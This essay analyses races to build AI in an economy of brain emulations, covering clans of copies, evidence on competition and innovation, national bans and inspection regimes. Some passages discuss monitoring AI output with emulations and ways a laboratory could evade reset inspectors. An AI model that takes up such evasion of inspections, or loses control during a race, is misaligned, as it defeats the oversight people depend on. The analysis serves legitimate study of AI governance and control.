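Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether developers should share emulation technology openly. They think openness makes the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if those computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They see some reason to expect security is possible, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

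That recommendation conflicts with Salamon's argument, because a project that publishes its methods gives up its lead in emulation. It could still keep its AI research secret, but its lead would then depend on that research alone. Secrecy and openness both require secure computers. Without them, a secretive leader may lose its work to whichever rival is best at stealing, and openness would give capable emulations to people who could get more hardware by hacking.

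### Using the lead

A leader would have time to be careful if it had plenty of fast hardware, its rivals faced long physical delays, and nobody could steal its work. It would also have to know that it was ahead. For much of the Second World War, the Americans did not know how far ahead they were in building an atomic bomb. They hurried because they feared Germany would build one first, but the German project was nowhere near doing so. An emulation project that thought its rival might be two weeks behind would have the same reason to hurry, even if the real gap was four months.

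The leader could do much of its safety work before it trained a dangerous system. Its researchers could develop theory, build tools for inspecting the new AI, and design tests that needed little machine time. The leader could also examine its own staff unusually closely. Salamon describes starting an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state, testing its behavior, and then giving it a carefully limited role. She accepts that moral objections might prevent this.

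In the abstract, Salamon also argues that running many copies of fast emulations would make less humanlike AI easier to monitor. This would help, but it would take a lot of hardware. Suppose an AI model writes 100 words a second on 16 chips. A person reads about four words a second, so an emulation at 1,000 times human speed could read everything that 40 copies of the model wrote. Those copies would use 640 chips, while the emulation would need about four million. Even if engineers made emulations a thousand times more efficient, the emulation would still need about six times as much hardware as the copies it was checking. In practice, emulations could read only a sample of the output, and software that needs less hardware would have to choose most of that sample.

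Extra speed also doesn't help a researcher understand something beyond their ability. The online book index *brain emulation* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom suggests that emulations might be faster and more numerous than humans without being better thinkers. He expects AI to be easier to control when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is small. The leader could keep that gap smaller by building a series of slightly better systems and using each tested system to help check the next.

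Building several systems takes calendar time, since each needs its own training and tests. Suppose each takes three months to train and two to test, while the rival trains one system and doesn't test it. A leader four years ahead could build and test ten systems, one after another, and still finish first. With a lead of four months, it could build and test only one.

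## Would firms and clans of copies push harder, or hold back?

The race models treat each competitor as a single player that wants to win. But a clan has many members, and it can do things to them, such as deleting them, that no employer could do to its staff. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that clans whose members accept deletion would come to dominate an unregulated labour market.

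Shulman's argument starts with saved states, which Hanson's employers would use too. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so a clan could start a copy from a member's best moment whenever a short task came up. The clan would delete the copy when it finished and give its hardware to a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour or so. For a longer job, a member would first learn what it required, and the clan would then save her again.

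Mass testing could bring gains that build on each other. The clan could teach a skill in different ways to thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Some methods would work only on the person they were developed on, so rival clans couldn't use them.

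Many people would refuse to live like this, but a clan needs only one willing founder. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the traveller dies. Someone who holds the first view might think that being deleted and restarted from last night's backup is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. The survey is weak evidence that people would accept deletion, because it asked about a person's successor and not about copies living at the same time.

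The final step is the competition for hardware that Shulman described in 2008. When wages are at subsistence level, a slightly more productive clan can outbid emulations that value their own survival.

### Contracts instead of devotion

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. He pointed out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough food. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights within a clan would cost little more.

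This objection holds up well for ordinary work. In Hanson's own book, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, emulations make short-lived copies of themselves called "spurs", which may run for a couple of subjective hours and end when a chore is done. This is close to Shulman's first mechanism, but without a superorganism. But competitive pressure remains, because a worker who can't match the spurs' productivity loses her job whether the spurs act from loyalty or under contract.

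Contracts work less well for secret research. A copy that is about to end has little to lose by leaking what it knows. Hanson expects clans to be held liable for their members' crimes, so the copy's clan would be liable for the leak, but only if someone traced it.

Hanson also objects that copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that kept returning to a single version would therefore innovate much less. For example, an AI researcher might spend ten subjective years learning why certain training runs fail. The clan could save her afterwards, but it couldn't easily combine her knowledge with what a colleague had learned from ten years on something else.

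A research clan would therefore have to let its specialists live long and diverge from one another. Its largest advantage would be in short, repeatable tasks, many of which existing AI could do on far less hardware.

### Risky changes to workers

Shulman worries mainly that competition would force clans to adopt dangerous alterations. Suppose an alteration raises output by 5 percent but drives one copy in a hundred insane each year. The clan restarts each insane copy from a backup and loses a month of its work, which reduces total output by less than a tenth of a percent. Once other clans adopt the alteration and wages fall to match, a clan that refuses it earns nearly 5 percent less than its hardware costs.

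An employer would soon notice if an emulation went insane, but a change in its values might not reduce its output. In an AI laboratory, a change that made researchers worry less about danger might even raise their measured output, because they would skip checks and finish sooner. Teams in the race models choose to cut safety, but clans could end up with reckless researchers without intending to, by copying whoever produced the most.

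This might not go very far. An insane researcher with access to a dangerous system could do its clan much more harm than the loss of a month's work, so clans would have reason to screen such researchers carefully. Hanson also argues that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. That is reasonable for loyalty, but evolution never selected people for millions of identical office jobs, so it may be easier to improve minds for that work.

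Shulman thinks that, over time, such changes could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. He suggests selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that the clans descended from them start with good values.

### Altered emulations or de novo AI?

A clan looking for an advantage could alter its own members or pay for research on de novo AI, but altering members would usually be quicker. At a hypothetical price of $10,000 a year per emulation, testing a million altered copies for one subjective week each costs $192 million. If the result lets 100 million members do their jobs on 5 percent less hardware, the clan saves $50 billion a year and recovers the cost of the test in a day and a half. If the test fails, the clan has lost little and can try something else.

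But these gains would run out sooner. Hanson assumes that engineers could make only a limited set of tweaks, and a tweaked emulation would still have to store a whole brain's synapses. It might need half the hardware of an ordinary emulation, while de novo AI might need a thousandth. Rival clans would also find many of the same improvements, so wages would fall to the new, lower cost of running an emulation. The clans would then earn no more than before, and de novo AI would be the largest advantage left.

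Competition would therefore probably push clans to alter emulated brains first and build de novo AI soon afterwards. If Yudkowsky is right that engineers can't shrink a mind very far without understanding it, clans would also learn much of what they needed to design a mind from scratch by running millions of experiments on altered brains. In an economy that had inherited the general AI models of 2026, clans would have little reason to wait, because small improvements to those models would also bring quick profits.

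### Paying for research without a profit margin

Workers on subsistence wages can't fund research, but the owners of hardware could. In the earlier example of monthly doubling, capital earns 95 percent a month after wear and tear. Owners therefore have plenty of money to invest, but research has to compete with building more factories and emulations.

A dollar reinvested at that rate grows to about $13,000 in ten months. A ten-month research project needs an expected return of at least that much for each dollar spent at the start, which rules out nearly any project with a fixed prize. But if the prize is a share of all jobs, it grows with the economy, about 1,100-fold over the ten months. The prize, valued at the economy's starting size, then has to be worth only 12 times the project's cost. For a one-month project, it has to be worth only 1.3 times the cost.

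Fast growth would therefore favour short projects, which is another reason to expect alterations first. It wouldn't stop firms from funding de novo AI, because a successful project could capture a large share of the economy. If output doubled every two years instead, long projects would be at much less of a disadvantage.

Whoever funds the research also has to keep some of the gain to profit from it. Shulman points out that if an improved emulation multiplies as fast as it can, its copies drive wages down and capture little of the value they create. Patents and copyrights could limit copying, but labour would be a much larger share of business costs than software is today, so firms would be more tempted to pirate emulations.

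A superorganism could solve part of this problem without going to court, because its members wouldn't undercut one another. If they needed 20 percent less hardware than their rivals, they could charge just under $10,000 for work that cost them $8,000. On 100 million jobs, they would earn almost $200 billion a year, enough to pay for nearly two teams of 10,000 researchers running at 1,000 times human speed. But a rival that stole one improved copy could sell the same work for $8,001, so Hanson is right that even a superorganism would need legal protection.

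### Evidence on competition and innovation

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition increases innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that competition removes the profits that reward research and help fund it. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because the new profits partly replace those the monopolist already earns.

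Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence for both views. They studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Their measure of competition, c, was 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, after allowing for an 8.5 percent cost of capital. The preferred fit was

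patents ∝ exp(387.46c − 204.55c²).

This curve is an upside-down U that peaks at a margin of about 5 percent:

| Average profit margin | Patents, relative to the peak |
| --- | --- |
| 13% | 30% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5.3% | 100% |
| 2% | 80% |
| 0% | 56% |

Innovation might itself change how competitive an industry is, so Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. This hardly changed the curve relating competition to innovation.

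They explain it with a model of industries that contain two firms each. When the firms are level, innovation is a way to escape a price war, so tougher competition makes both work harder. When one is behind, tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it does less. A level firm's research effort is

√(h² + 2dp) − h

where p is a leader's profit, d is competition on a scale from 0.5 (level firms collude fully) to 1 (they don't collude), and h is the rate at which a follower catches up just by copying. With p at 0.5 and h at 0.3, moving from full collusion to none raises a level firm's effort from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowers a follower's from 0.38 to 0.24. Total innovation rises from 0.785 to 0.804, then falls back to 0.790 as more industries come to have one firm behind.

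If h is 0.5 instead, total innovation keeps rising as competition gets fiercer, from 0.77 to 0.86. Copying would probably be easy in an emulation economy, where secrets leak and rival laboratories employ copies of the same people. In that case, the model predicts that fiercer competition would always bring more innovation.

Later studies support the rising part of the curve more than the falling part. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" but that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 paper. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the data with a curve that could level off instead of falling, and still found a rise and then a fall, with a probability of over 99 percent. But that result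 assumes the curve has the same shape in every industry, and he remained concerned about how the original paper measured competition and innovation. *Innovation and competition* (2012) split the same data at a break in the early 1980s and found a positive relationship before it and none after.

Studies of other countries also disagree. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, and suggested that American rivals were further apart in technology than British ones. Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014) also studied American manufacturing, but found faster technological progress in more competitive industries. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2024) found an inverted U in a global sample, with different effects on established firms and new entrants.

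Griffith and Van Reenen report that competition from China after 2001 raised patenting in Europe, while a study of American industries found that it lowered patenting. *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* reproduced the American result for whole industries, then compared individual electronics firms by how closely their product descriptions matched those of the new Chinese exporters. The American firms with the closest matches increased their patenting compared with the others and moved into new technologies. This suggests that firms try to innovate their way out of direct competition, even when innovation across their industry declines.

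Thin profit margins could still make research harder to fund. One study covered by Griffith and Van Reenen found that American firms innovated more while they belonged to illegal cartels. The study's explanation is that they had more money for research. *The Effect of Credit Rationing on the Shape of the Competition-Innovation Relationship* (Bena 2008) found that limited access to finance reduces research most when competition is either very strong or very weak. An emulation firm with no profit margin would depend on outside investors, who might want to see its secret research before paying for it. A large clan that funded its own research wouldn't have to disclose it to outsiders.

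Even if the 2005 curve applied fully to emulation firms, cutting margins from 5 percent to zero would reduce innovation by a little under half. That reduction matters much less than being able to copy researchers and run them 1,000 times faster. Patents by British companies are also a poor guide to research on a technology that could replace most workers. The evidence gives no good reason to think that extreme competition would stop firms from developing de novo AI.

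### Fewer independent racers

The best argument for restraint is that copies with the same aims have no reason to race one another. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, an essay about companies run by copies of one AI, argues that companies stop growing mainly because people with different aims are hard to coordinate. A company whose workers all shared its chief executive's aims could grow much larger. *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines copies of one executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. If clans grew this way, the economy might have a few very large competitors instead of dozens of laboratories, and in the 2013 model that would make the race safer.

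Large clans might also keep wages above subsistence, which would change what they gained from de novo AI. Suppose an emulation's hardware costs $10,000 a year and the AI needs a tenth of it:

| Yearly wage | Clan's gain per job if nobody else would build the AI | Clan's gain per job if a rival otherwise would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $11,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $9,000 | $19,000 |

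A clan with no rival would gain only the saving on hardware from building de novo AI, because it already earns the rest of the profit from its jobs. If a rival would otherwise take those jobs, the clan also stands to lose its existing profit. A rich clan therefore has less reason than a newcomer to start a race, though it has just as much reason to win once one has begun.

Hard-disk manufacturers faced the same choice between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had lower costs and good reason to get ahead of newcomers, but they innovated less because new drives would have taken sales from their old ones. A few rich clans might be similarly slow, but high wages would attract newcomers, who could rent copies of skilled researchers and would have no existing profits to protect.

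Hanson doubts that clans would stay united at this scale. Species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as a team or firm, but much less in large ones, such as a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, so their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He accepts that copies of one highly trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than other workers, but expects this to make organisations only somewhat larger.

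His comparison with human organisations is weaker for copies, which start with the same memories and values. But copies doing research in an AI race would soon diverge. After one month at 1,000 times human speed, two copies would each have lived 83 separate years. A clan could keep resetting its short-term workers, but resetting its researchers would erase what they had learned. It might instead reset only the few leaders who decided how fast to develop AI, and rely on ordinary contracts to control everyone else.

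Those leaders might not be in charge. Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that if emulations are robot-like, they would belong to their human owners' teams and wouldn't form clans. Copies in rival laboratories would then race whenever their owners told them to. Even if no one owned the copies, an employer that suspected them of slowing down together could hire from several clans.

Clans with different aims could still agree to slow down if they could check on each other. Shulman proposes inspection teams with a copy from each clan, running inside open-source software that none of them could tamper with. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only in public messages too short to hide a code. After an inspection, the clans would return the team to its saved state so that no inspector could take secrets back to its clan. The reset would also erase anything the inspectors had learned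 about the laboratory, while its researchers kept everything they knew. A laboratory could exploit that by changing its methods faster than fresh inspectors could understand them.

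## Could a state afford to restrain its emulations?

A government could forbid what competition pushes firms and clans to do, for example by banning risky alterations to emulations, limiting copying, or outlawing research on de novo AI. Shulman doubts that a country acting alone could keep such rules for long. If economies double every few weeks, a country with more productive workers could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would then drop their own rules to keep up, or come under the leader's influence, and the leader might spread its values by force. Shulman was writing about rules against superorganisms, but his argument applies to any rule that slows growth.

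### How fast a gap opens

Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One doubles every d₁ weeks. The other has stricter rules and doubles every d₂ weeks. After t weeks,

size of the first / size of the second = 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂).

With doubling times of four and five weeks, the first country's economy doubles 13 times in a year and the second's doubles 10.4 times. That difference of 2.6 doublings makes the first economy about six times as large as the second. With doubling times of 15 and 18.75 years, which are in the same proportion but close to the present pace, the same gap would take 195 years to open.

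A government today could therefore keep a rule that cut its growth by a fifth for decades, and drop it later at modest cost. In the emulation economy, the gap would double every 20 weeks. But much depends on how fast emulation economies grow. If the first country's economy doubled every two years, as in one version of Hanson's conservative model, and the second's every two and a half, a sixfold gap would take about 26 years to develop.

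Growth this fast would also run into physical limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview about economies run by AI, Shulman puts human energy use at about 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5 percent of that sunlight would let output grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings, if energy use grew in proportion. The faster country would reach this limit after 40 weeks, when it was four times its rival's size. The slower one would reach it ten weeks later and catch up.

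The gap would last only if the leader used its head start to take resources that nobody owns, which Shulman thinks it might do. Most sunlight falls on oceans and other places outside any country's territory, and there is far more energy in space. A country that doubled its robots 12 times in a year would have 4,096 times as many, and could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before a rival one year behind had started.

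### The price of banning de novo AI

A ban on de novo AI costs little until a rival has the AI. After that, the cost depends on how much faster the rival grows, which in turn depends on how much hardware the AI saves. Let h be the share of all capital that runs emulations whose jobs the AI could take, and let r again be the fraction of their hardware that the AI needs. If owners reinvest the saving, and ignoring wear and tear,

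new doubling time = old doubling time × (1 − h + hr).

In an economy that manufactures its own workers, cheaper workers permanently raise the growth rate because the same output takes less capital to produce. The table assumes that emulation economies double every five weeks and that the AI needs a tenth of the hardware.

| Share of capital the AI can replace (h) | Rival's new doubling time | Rival twice as large after | Rival ten times as large after |
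| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.8 weeks | 2 years | 6.8 years |
| 20% | 4.1 weeks | 23 weeks | 76 weeks |
| 50% | 2.75 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 80% | 1.4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6.5 weeks |

Because emulations' wages mostly pay for hardware, a country would be near the bottom of the table if a general AI could do most jobs, and near the top if the AI could do only a few.

A country that refused AI agents today would face the same choice, but would fall behind over a working lifetime. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 and estimated that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If growth without them were 3 percent a year, a country that refused them would take about 50 years to fall behind by a factor of six.

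A temporary ban sets a country back much less than a permanent one. If a country's AI arrives ten weeks after its rival's, the rival's economy ends up about a third larger if h is 20 percent and three times as large if h is 50 percent. The delay gives safety researchers running at 1,000 times human speed 192 subjective years to work. A ten-week pause delays the AI by ten weeks whether it comes early or late, but researchers learn more from a late pause because they have a nearly finished system to study. In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman similarly argues for saving political willingness to pause for when AI is close to automating its own improvement.

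The country would also have to pay for enforcement. Shulman suggests that governments might need emulated police, and notes that a superorganism could supply as many officers as there are other residents. If emulations use half of all capital, doubling their number to get the same work done would raise the economy's doubling time from 5 weeks to 7.5. After a year, a rival without such a police force would be 11 times as large, even if nobody had built de novo AI. With one officer for every hundred workers, the country would be only about 4 percent smaller than its rival after a year, but the police might miss a secret laboratory that used only a thousandth of the country's hardware.

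A state could limit the growth it loses to a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping existing AI applications. An emulation state that did this would give up only the gains from newer systems. It could also import machines designed by foreign AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to stop them from copying its technology. Without that effort, a country with a ban could copy new robots and factories and give up only the AI itself. If it also bought AI services from abroad, it would keep more of the growth, but its rival would control a large part of its workforce.

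### From a larger economy to a stronger army

A country with six times the output of another can't necessarily conquer it, because nuclear weapons let fairly small states deter much larger ones. In his interview, Shulman explains how a big enough industrial lead might end this protection. The leading country could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and send tiny drones to find and sabotage the missiles before launch. He thinks a contest with a country one or two years behind might be "no contest".

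That describes a country that misses a year of explosive growth, whereas an emulation state that banned de novo AI would still be growing very fast. If h were 20 percent, its rival would be about five times its size after a year, which seems too small a lead to make a nuclear arsenal useless. If h were 50 percent, the rival would be about 365 times its size, assuming the rival had the energy to keep growing, and Shulman's argument would be much more convincing.

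Shulman also expects some countries to attract industry by offering looser rules, as the United Arab Emirates has tried to do. Suppose such a haven starts with 1 percent of the world economy while everyone else bans de novo AI. With h at 50 percent, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in 40 weeks. But it would have to grow about 27,000-fold in that time, and its own territory could not supply enough power. It would therefore have to spread into other countries or across the oceans, and the large powers would have months to notice and stop it.

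Shulman argues that countries' restrictions on other profitable technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops, are poor precedents for restraining emulations. No country became militarily helpless because it built too few nuclear power stations. When the great powers faced nuclear weapons, they either built their own or relied on an ally that had them.

### Why the slower country might attack

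Suppose the slower country in the first example is considering a war while the two economies are still equal. It has an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy a share c of everything the winner gains or keeps. If it waits a year, it will have a seventh of the combined economy, and it expects to keep no more than that. War then offers the larger expected share if

(1 − c) / 2 > 1/7,

which is true for any c below 71 percent. At today's pace, the country would have 195 years to change its rules, find allies or copy its rival. With only a year, its leaders might see war as their last chance to avoid being at the other country's mercy.

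This compares shares of the world economy, not amounts. Without a war, the slower country's own output still grows about 1,350-fold during the year. A government that cared mainly about living standards would be content to wait, and a cautious one would not accept a 50% chance of ruin. The temptation not to wait comes from fear of what the stronger country would do with its power.

Shulman adds that some emulation states might be less afraid of retaliation. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, either of which could destroy the other completely by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, or for emulations that value their own survival, but a superorganism would regard it as no worse than its everyday deletions because it could replace the lost members as it built new hardware.

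Fast growth makes this more plausible. Recovering from a 90 percent loss takes 3.3 doublings, which is 50 years if the economy doubles every 15 years but 13 weeks if it doubles every four weeks. Recovery would take longer if the retaliation hit chip plants. The example also leaves out other countries. If there were a third power of the same size, its economy would be at least ten times as large as the attacker's during those weeks.

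Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states might go to war because they expect the balance of power to change. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), their work implies that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps argues that uncertainty is more dangerous than AI's eventual arrival. States that can't tell what their rivals have or intend assume the worst, which can make striking early look rational. She thinks fast, visible development could be safer than a long period of secrecy. It seems less likely to be safer among emulation states. Fast development would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also open the gap in power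 sooner, and seeing that gap clearly might encourage an attack.

### Do states have to race?

People who expect a race often say that a country has no choice but to take part. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the current version of this claim, which is that the United States would have to keep racing because it couldn't be sure that China had slowed down too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous for whoever enters it.

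Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they could still win. But if rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race them. Katzke and Futerman think hiding so large a project is unlikely to work. And if rivals thought they could still win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

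A state that races to build AI might also lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves so abruptly that rivals can't respond, and methods for controlling it would have to keep up with the same jump. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which could end democracy at home.

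Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other is also restrained. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

or when p is above 11 percent. Very little trust is enough. But this result depends on the payoff from racing alone:

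| Payoff from racing alone | Trust needed for restraint |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

Katzke and Futerman chose a low payoff because they think even the winner of a race would be in great danger. Whether an emulation state that won would also be in great danger depends on what kind of advantage de novo AI gives it.

If the AI improved abruptly, most of the argument would still apply. But an emulation state might not need an abrupt improvement. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could gain a decisive advantage gradually, because its rivals would notice and could attack or copy the technology. When the gap doubles every six weeks, rivals have little time to do either. A state might therefore win with AI that was merely cheaper than emulations, and that it could control fairly easily. The payoff from racing alone would then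 be much higher than 2.

The danger to democracy might not deter an emulation state either. Shulman points out that a ruler could staff the army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal emulation, and regularly replace them with fresh copies before their views changed. Such a state would already have little democracy, and its ruler could put the same copies in charge of the AI.

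The danger of war would remain, and might be greater, because the slower country's generals could also be emulations. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience six weeks as 115 years, which is plenty of time to notice the gap and plan an attack. The case against racing is therefore weaker for emulation states than for the countries Katzke and Futerman had in mind, except where leaders expect their rivals to attack.

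### Restraint that rivals can check

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much verification could change. A country about to build superintelligence sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the country holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections reduced the 20 percent to 5 percent, the country would hold back out of self-interest alone.

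Inspections can also reveal military secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and that each inspection provided both reassurance and a chance to spy.

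Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. They think a superintelligence project meets both conditions, since it would need enormous purpose-built data centres. But in an emulation economy, nearly all work would happen in data centres, so a secret AI laboratory would look the same from outside as an accounting firm. Inspectors would have to go inside and see what the computers were doing. Shulman's joint inspection teams of copies could do this without taking secrets home.

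An agreement to slow the whole economy might be easier to check. Shulman suggests that even people who favour fast growth might accept doubling every year instead of every month. If a country secretly went back to doubling every five weeks, its economy would be about twice the size of its rival's after five and a half weeks, so inspectors would have to catch it quickly. But the country would have to build power plants and factories fast enough for satellites to detect, whereas a small AI laboratory could stay hidden.

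Countries could also trade technology for restraint, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering civilian nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that when winning matters a great deal, such deals can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. If the gap is too small, the country behind would rather compete, and if it is too large, the leader has no reason to share. Emulation states whose gap doubled every six weeks might pass through the middle range in a few months, so they would probably have to make the deal before either had working de novo AI.

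## Would emulations have their own reasons to go slowly?

De novo AI would make some people in an emulation economy richer and put others out of work. An emulated accountant who loses her job to cheaper software can't pay the rent on her hardware, so she stops running. The investor who owns that hardware can rent it to the software's makers instead. A retired human with shares in hardware firms also gets richer, but an accident with the AI could kill him.

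| | If the AI is safe | If it causes a disaster | Effect of a month's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation working for wages at 1,000 times human speed | Loses its job, and perhaps its life | Dies | 83 more subjective years of work |
| Owner of hardware | Earns higher returns | Loses everything | Waits a month for the higher returns |
| Retired human | Gets richer faster | Dies | Almost none |
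| Retired emulation running slowly | Keeps its savings, if it has any | Dies | Almost none |

Working emulations have the most to gain from delay. Hanson told MIT IDE that an emulation's useful career might last a subjective century, after which it would have to retire to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, that century takes about five weeks, so a five-week pause would let every emulation now working finish its career.

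A worker with enough savings would have less to fear. If capital doubles every month, anyone can live on the returns from one month's spending for as long as the growth lasts. Many humans could save that much. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 83 years in a month, so it would need to save 83 subjective years' worth of spending from a wage that barely covers its hardware.

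The AI's owners could easily support the workers they replaced. Software that needs a tenth of the hardware frees the other nine tenths, and an emulation that slows from 1,000 times human speed to human speed needs less than a hundredth of the hardware it used before. Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that emulations would raise total wealth, so governments could tax them to compensate humans who lost their jobs. He noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, since each emulation would have so little. A tax on de novo AI would instead take from rich owners to pay poor workers. But Hanson also warned that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone.

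A worker who retired on a pension would also depend on the AI being safe. Hanson expects slow retirement to be very cheap, but says instability in the emulation civilisation would limit how long slow retirees live. He hopes emulations will spare retired humans because the two groups share laws, markets and friendships. Retired emulations would have to hope that de novo AI spared them too, though it might have no friendships with them.

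### Who would decide?

According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan thinks humans would hold all the wealth in an emulation economy, while Hanson expects the human share to fall slowly. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson quotes Caplan's reasoning that most people and legal systems wouldn't regard emulations as human. Caplan also expects humans to choose docile workers, since they would decide at the start which brains to copy and under what conditions. Hanson replies that the most productive people alive today are nothing like robots.

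If Caplan is right, emulated workers couldn't stop their own replacement, and retired humans would make the decision. The retirees would have good reason to wait. Suppose de novo AI could replace half of all capital using a tenth of the hardware, which would cut the economy's doubling time from a month to 0.55 months. A retiree whose investments kept pace would then become a thousand times richer in five and a half months instead of ten. Few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying to get that money four and a half months sooner.

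Human owners would have trouble enforcing their caution, though. They would depend on fast emulations to run their firms, and while an owner slept for eight hours, those managers would have 11 subjective months to act without supervision. An owner might also suspect that other owners were less patient.

If Hanson is right, emulations would have more say. He thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, but votes weighted by speed might work. A worker running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 retirees at human speed, so the people whose jobs were at risk would have a large majority. They could ban de novo AI in their own city, but not in rival cities.

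However, Hanson expects clans to act as political units, and a clan's interests may differ from its members'. Suppose a clan has 100 million members who each earn $10,000 a year and cost $10,000 a year to run. If AI replaces them all, the clan's profit stays at zero. A clan that cares about its members' lives would count this as 100 million deaths, but a clan that cares only about its wealth would lose nothing, and would gain if it owned shares in the AI. Shulman's argument that competition favours self-sacrificing clans therefore weakens the case for expecting workers to vote for caution.

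Hanson also suggests that clans and cities might govern themselves with decision markets, in which speculators bet on how each policy would affect some measured outcome. Leaders then choose the policy with the best forecast. If the measure is profit, they could approve AI that puts most of the population out of work. The market would also underestimate the risk of extinction, because a trader who correctly bets that everyone will die can't collect. Hanson mentions long-term influence as another possible measure. That would give later harms more weight, but the market would still underestimate the risk of extinction.

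### The price of waiting a month

The high returns that would discourage other long research projects would also discourage safety research. If capital doubles every month, a project that pays off after a year has to return more than 4,096 times its cost.

Hanson expects fast growth to make capital less durable. Builders would quickly put up modular buildings that are less durable and less resistant to earthquakes than today's. An owner who plans to replace a building within months has little reason to strengthen it against an earthquake that comes once in 50 years. Firms might similarly take few precautions against rare AI accidents if each accident damaged only one firm.

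By the same arithmetic, a prize of fixed size loses half its present value if it comes a month later. Suppose a developer believes its AI is 70 percent likely to be safe, and that an unsafe AI would destroy everything. Let W be the developer's existing wealth, measured in multiples of the prize, and let q be the chance of safety after one more month of work. Waiting is better if

q × (W + 0.5) > 0.7 × (W + 1).

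| Existing wealth (W) | Chance of safety that would justify a month's delay |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None, since it would have to be above 100% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 20 | 72% |

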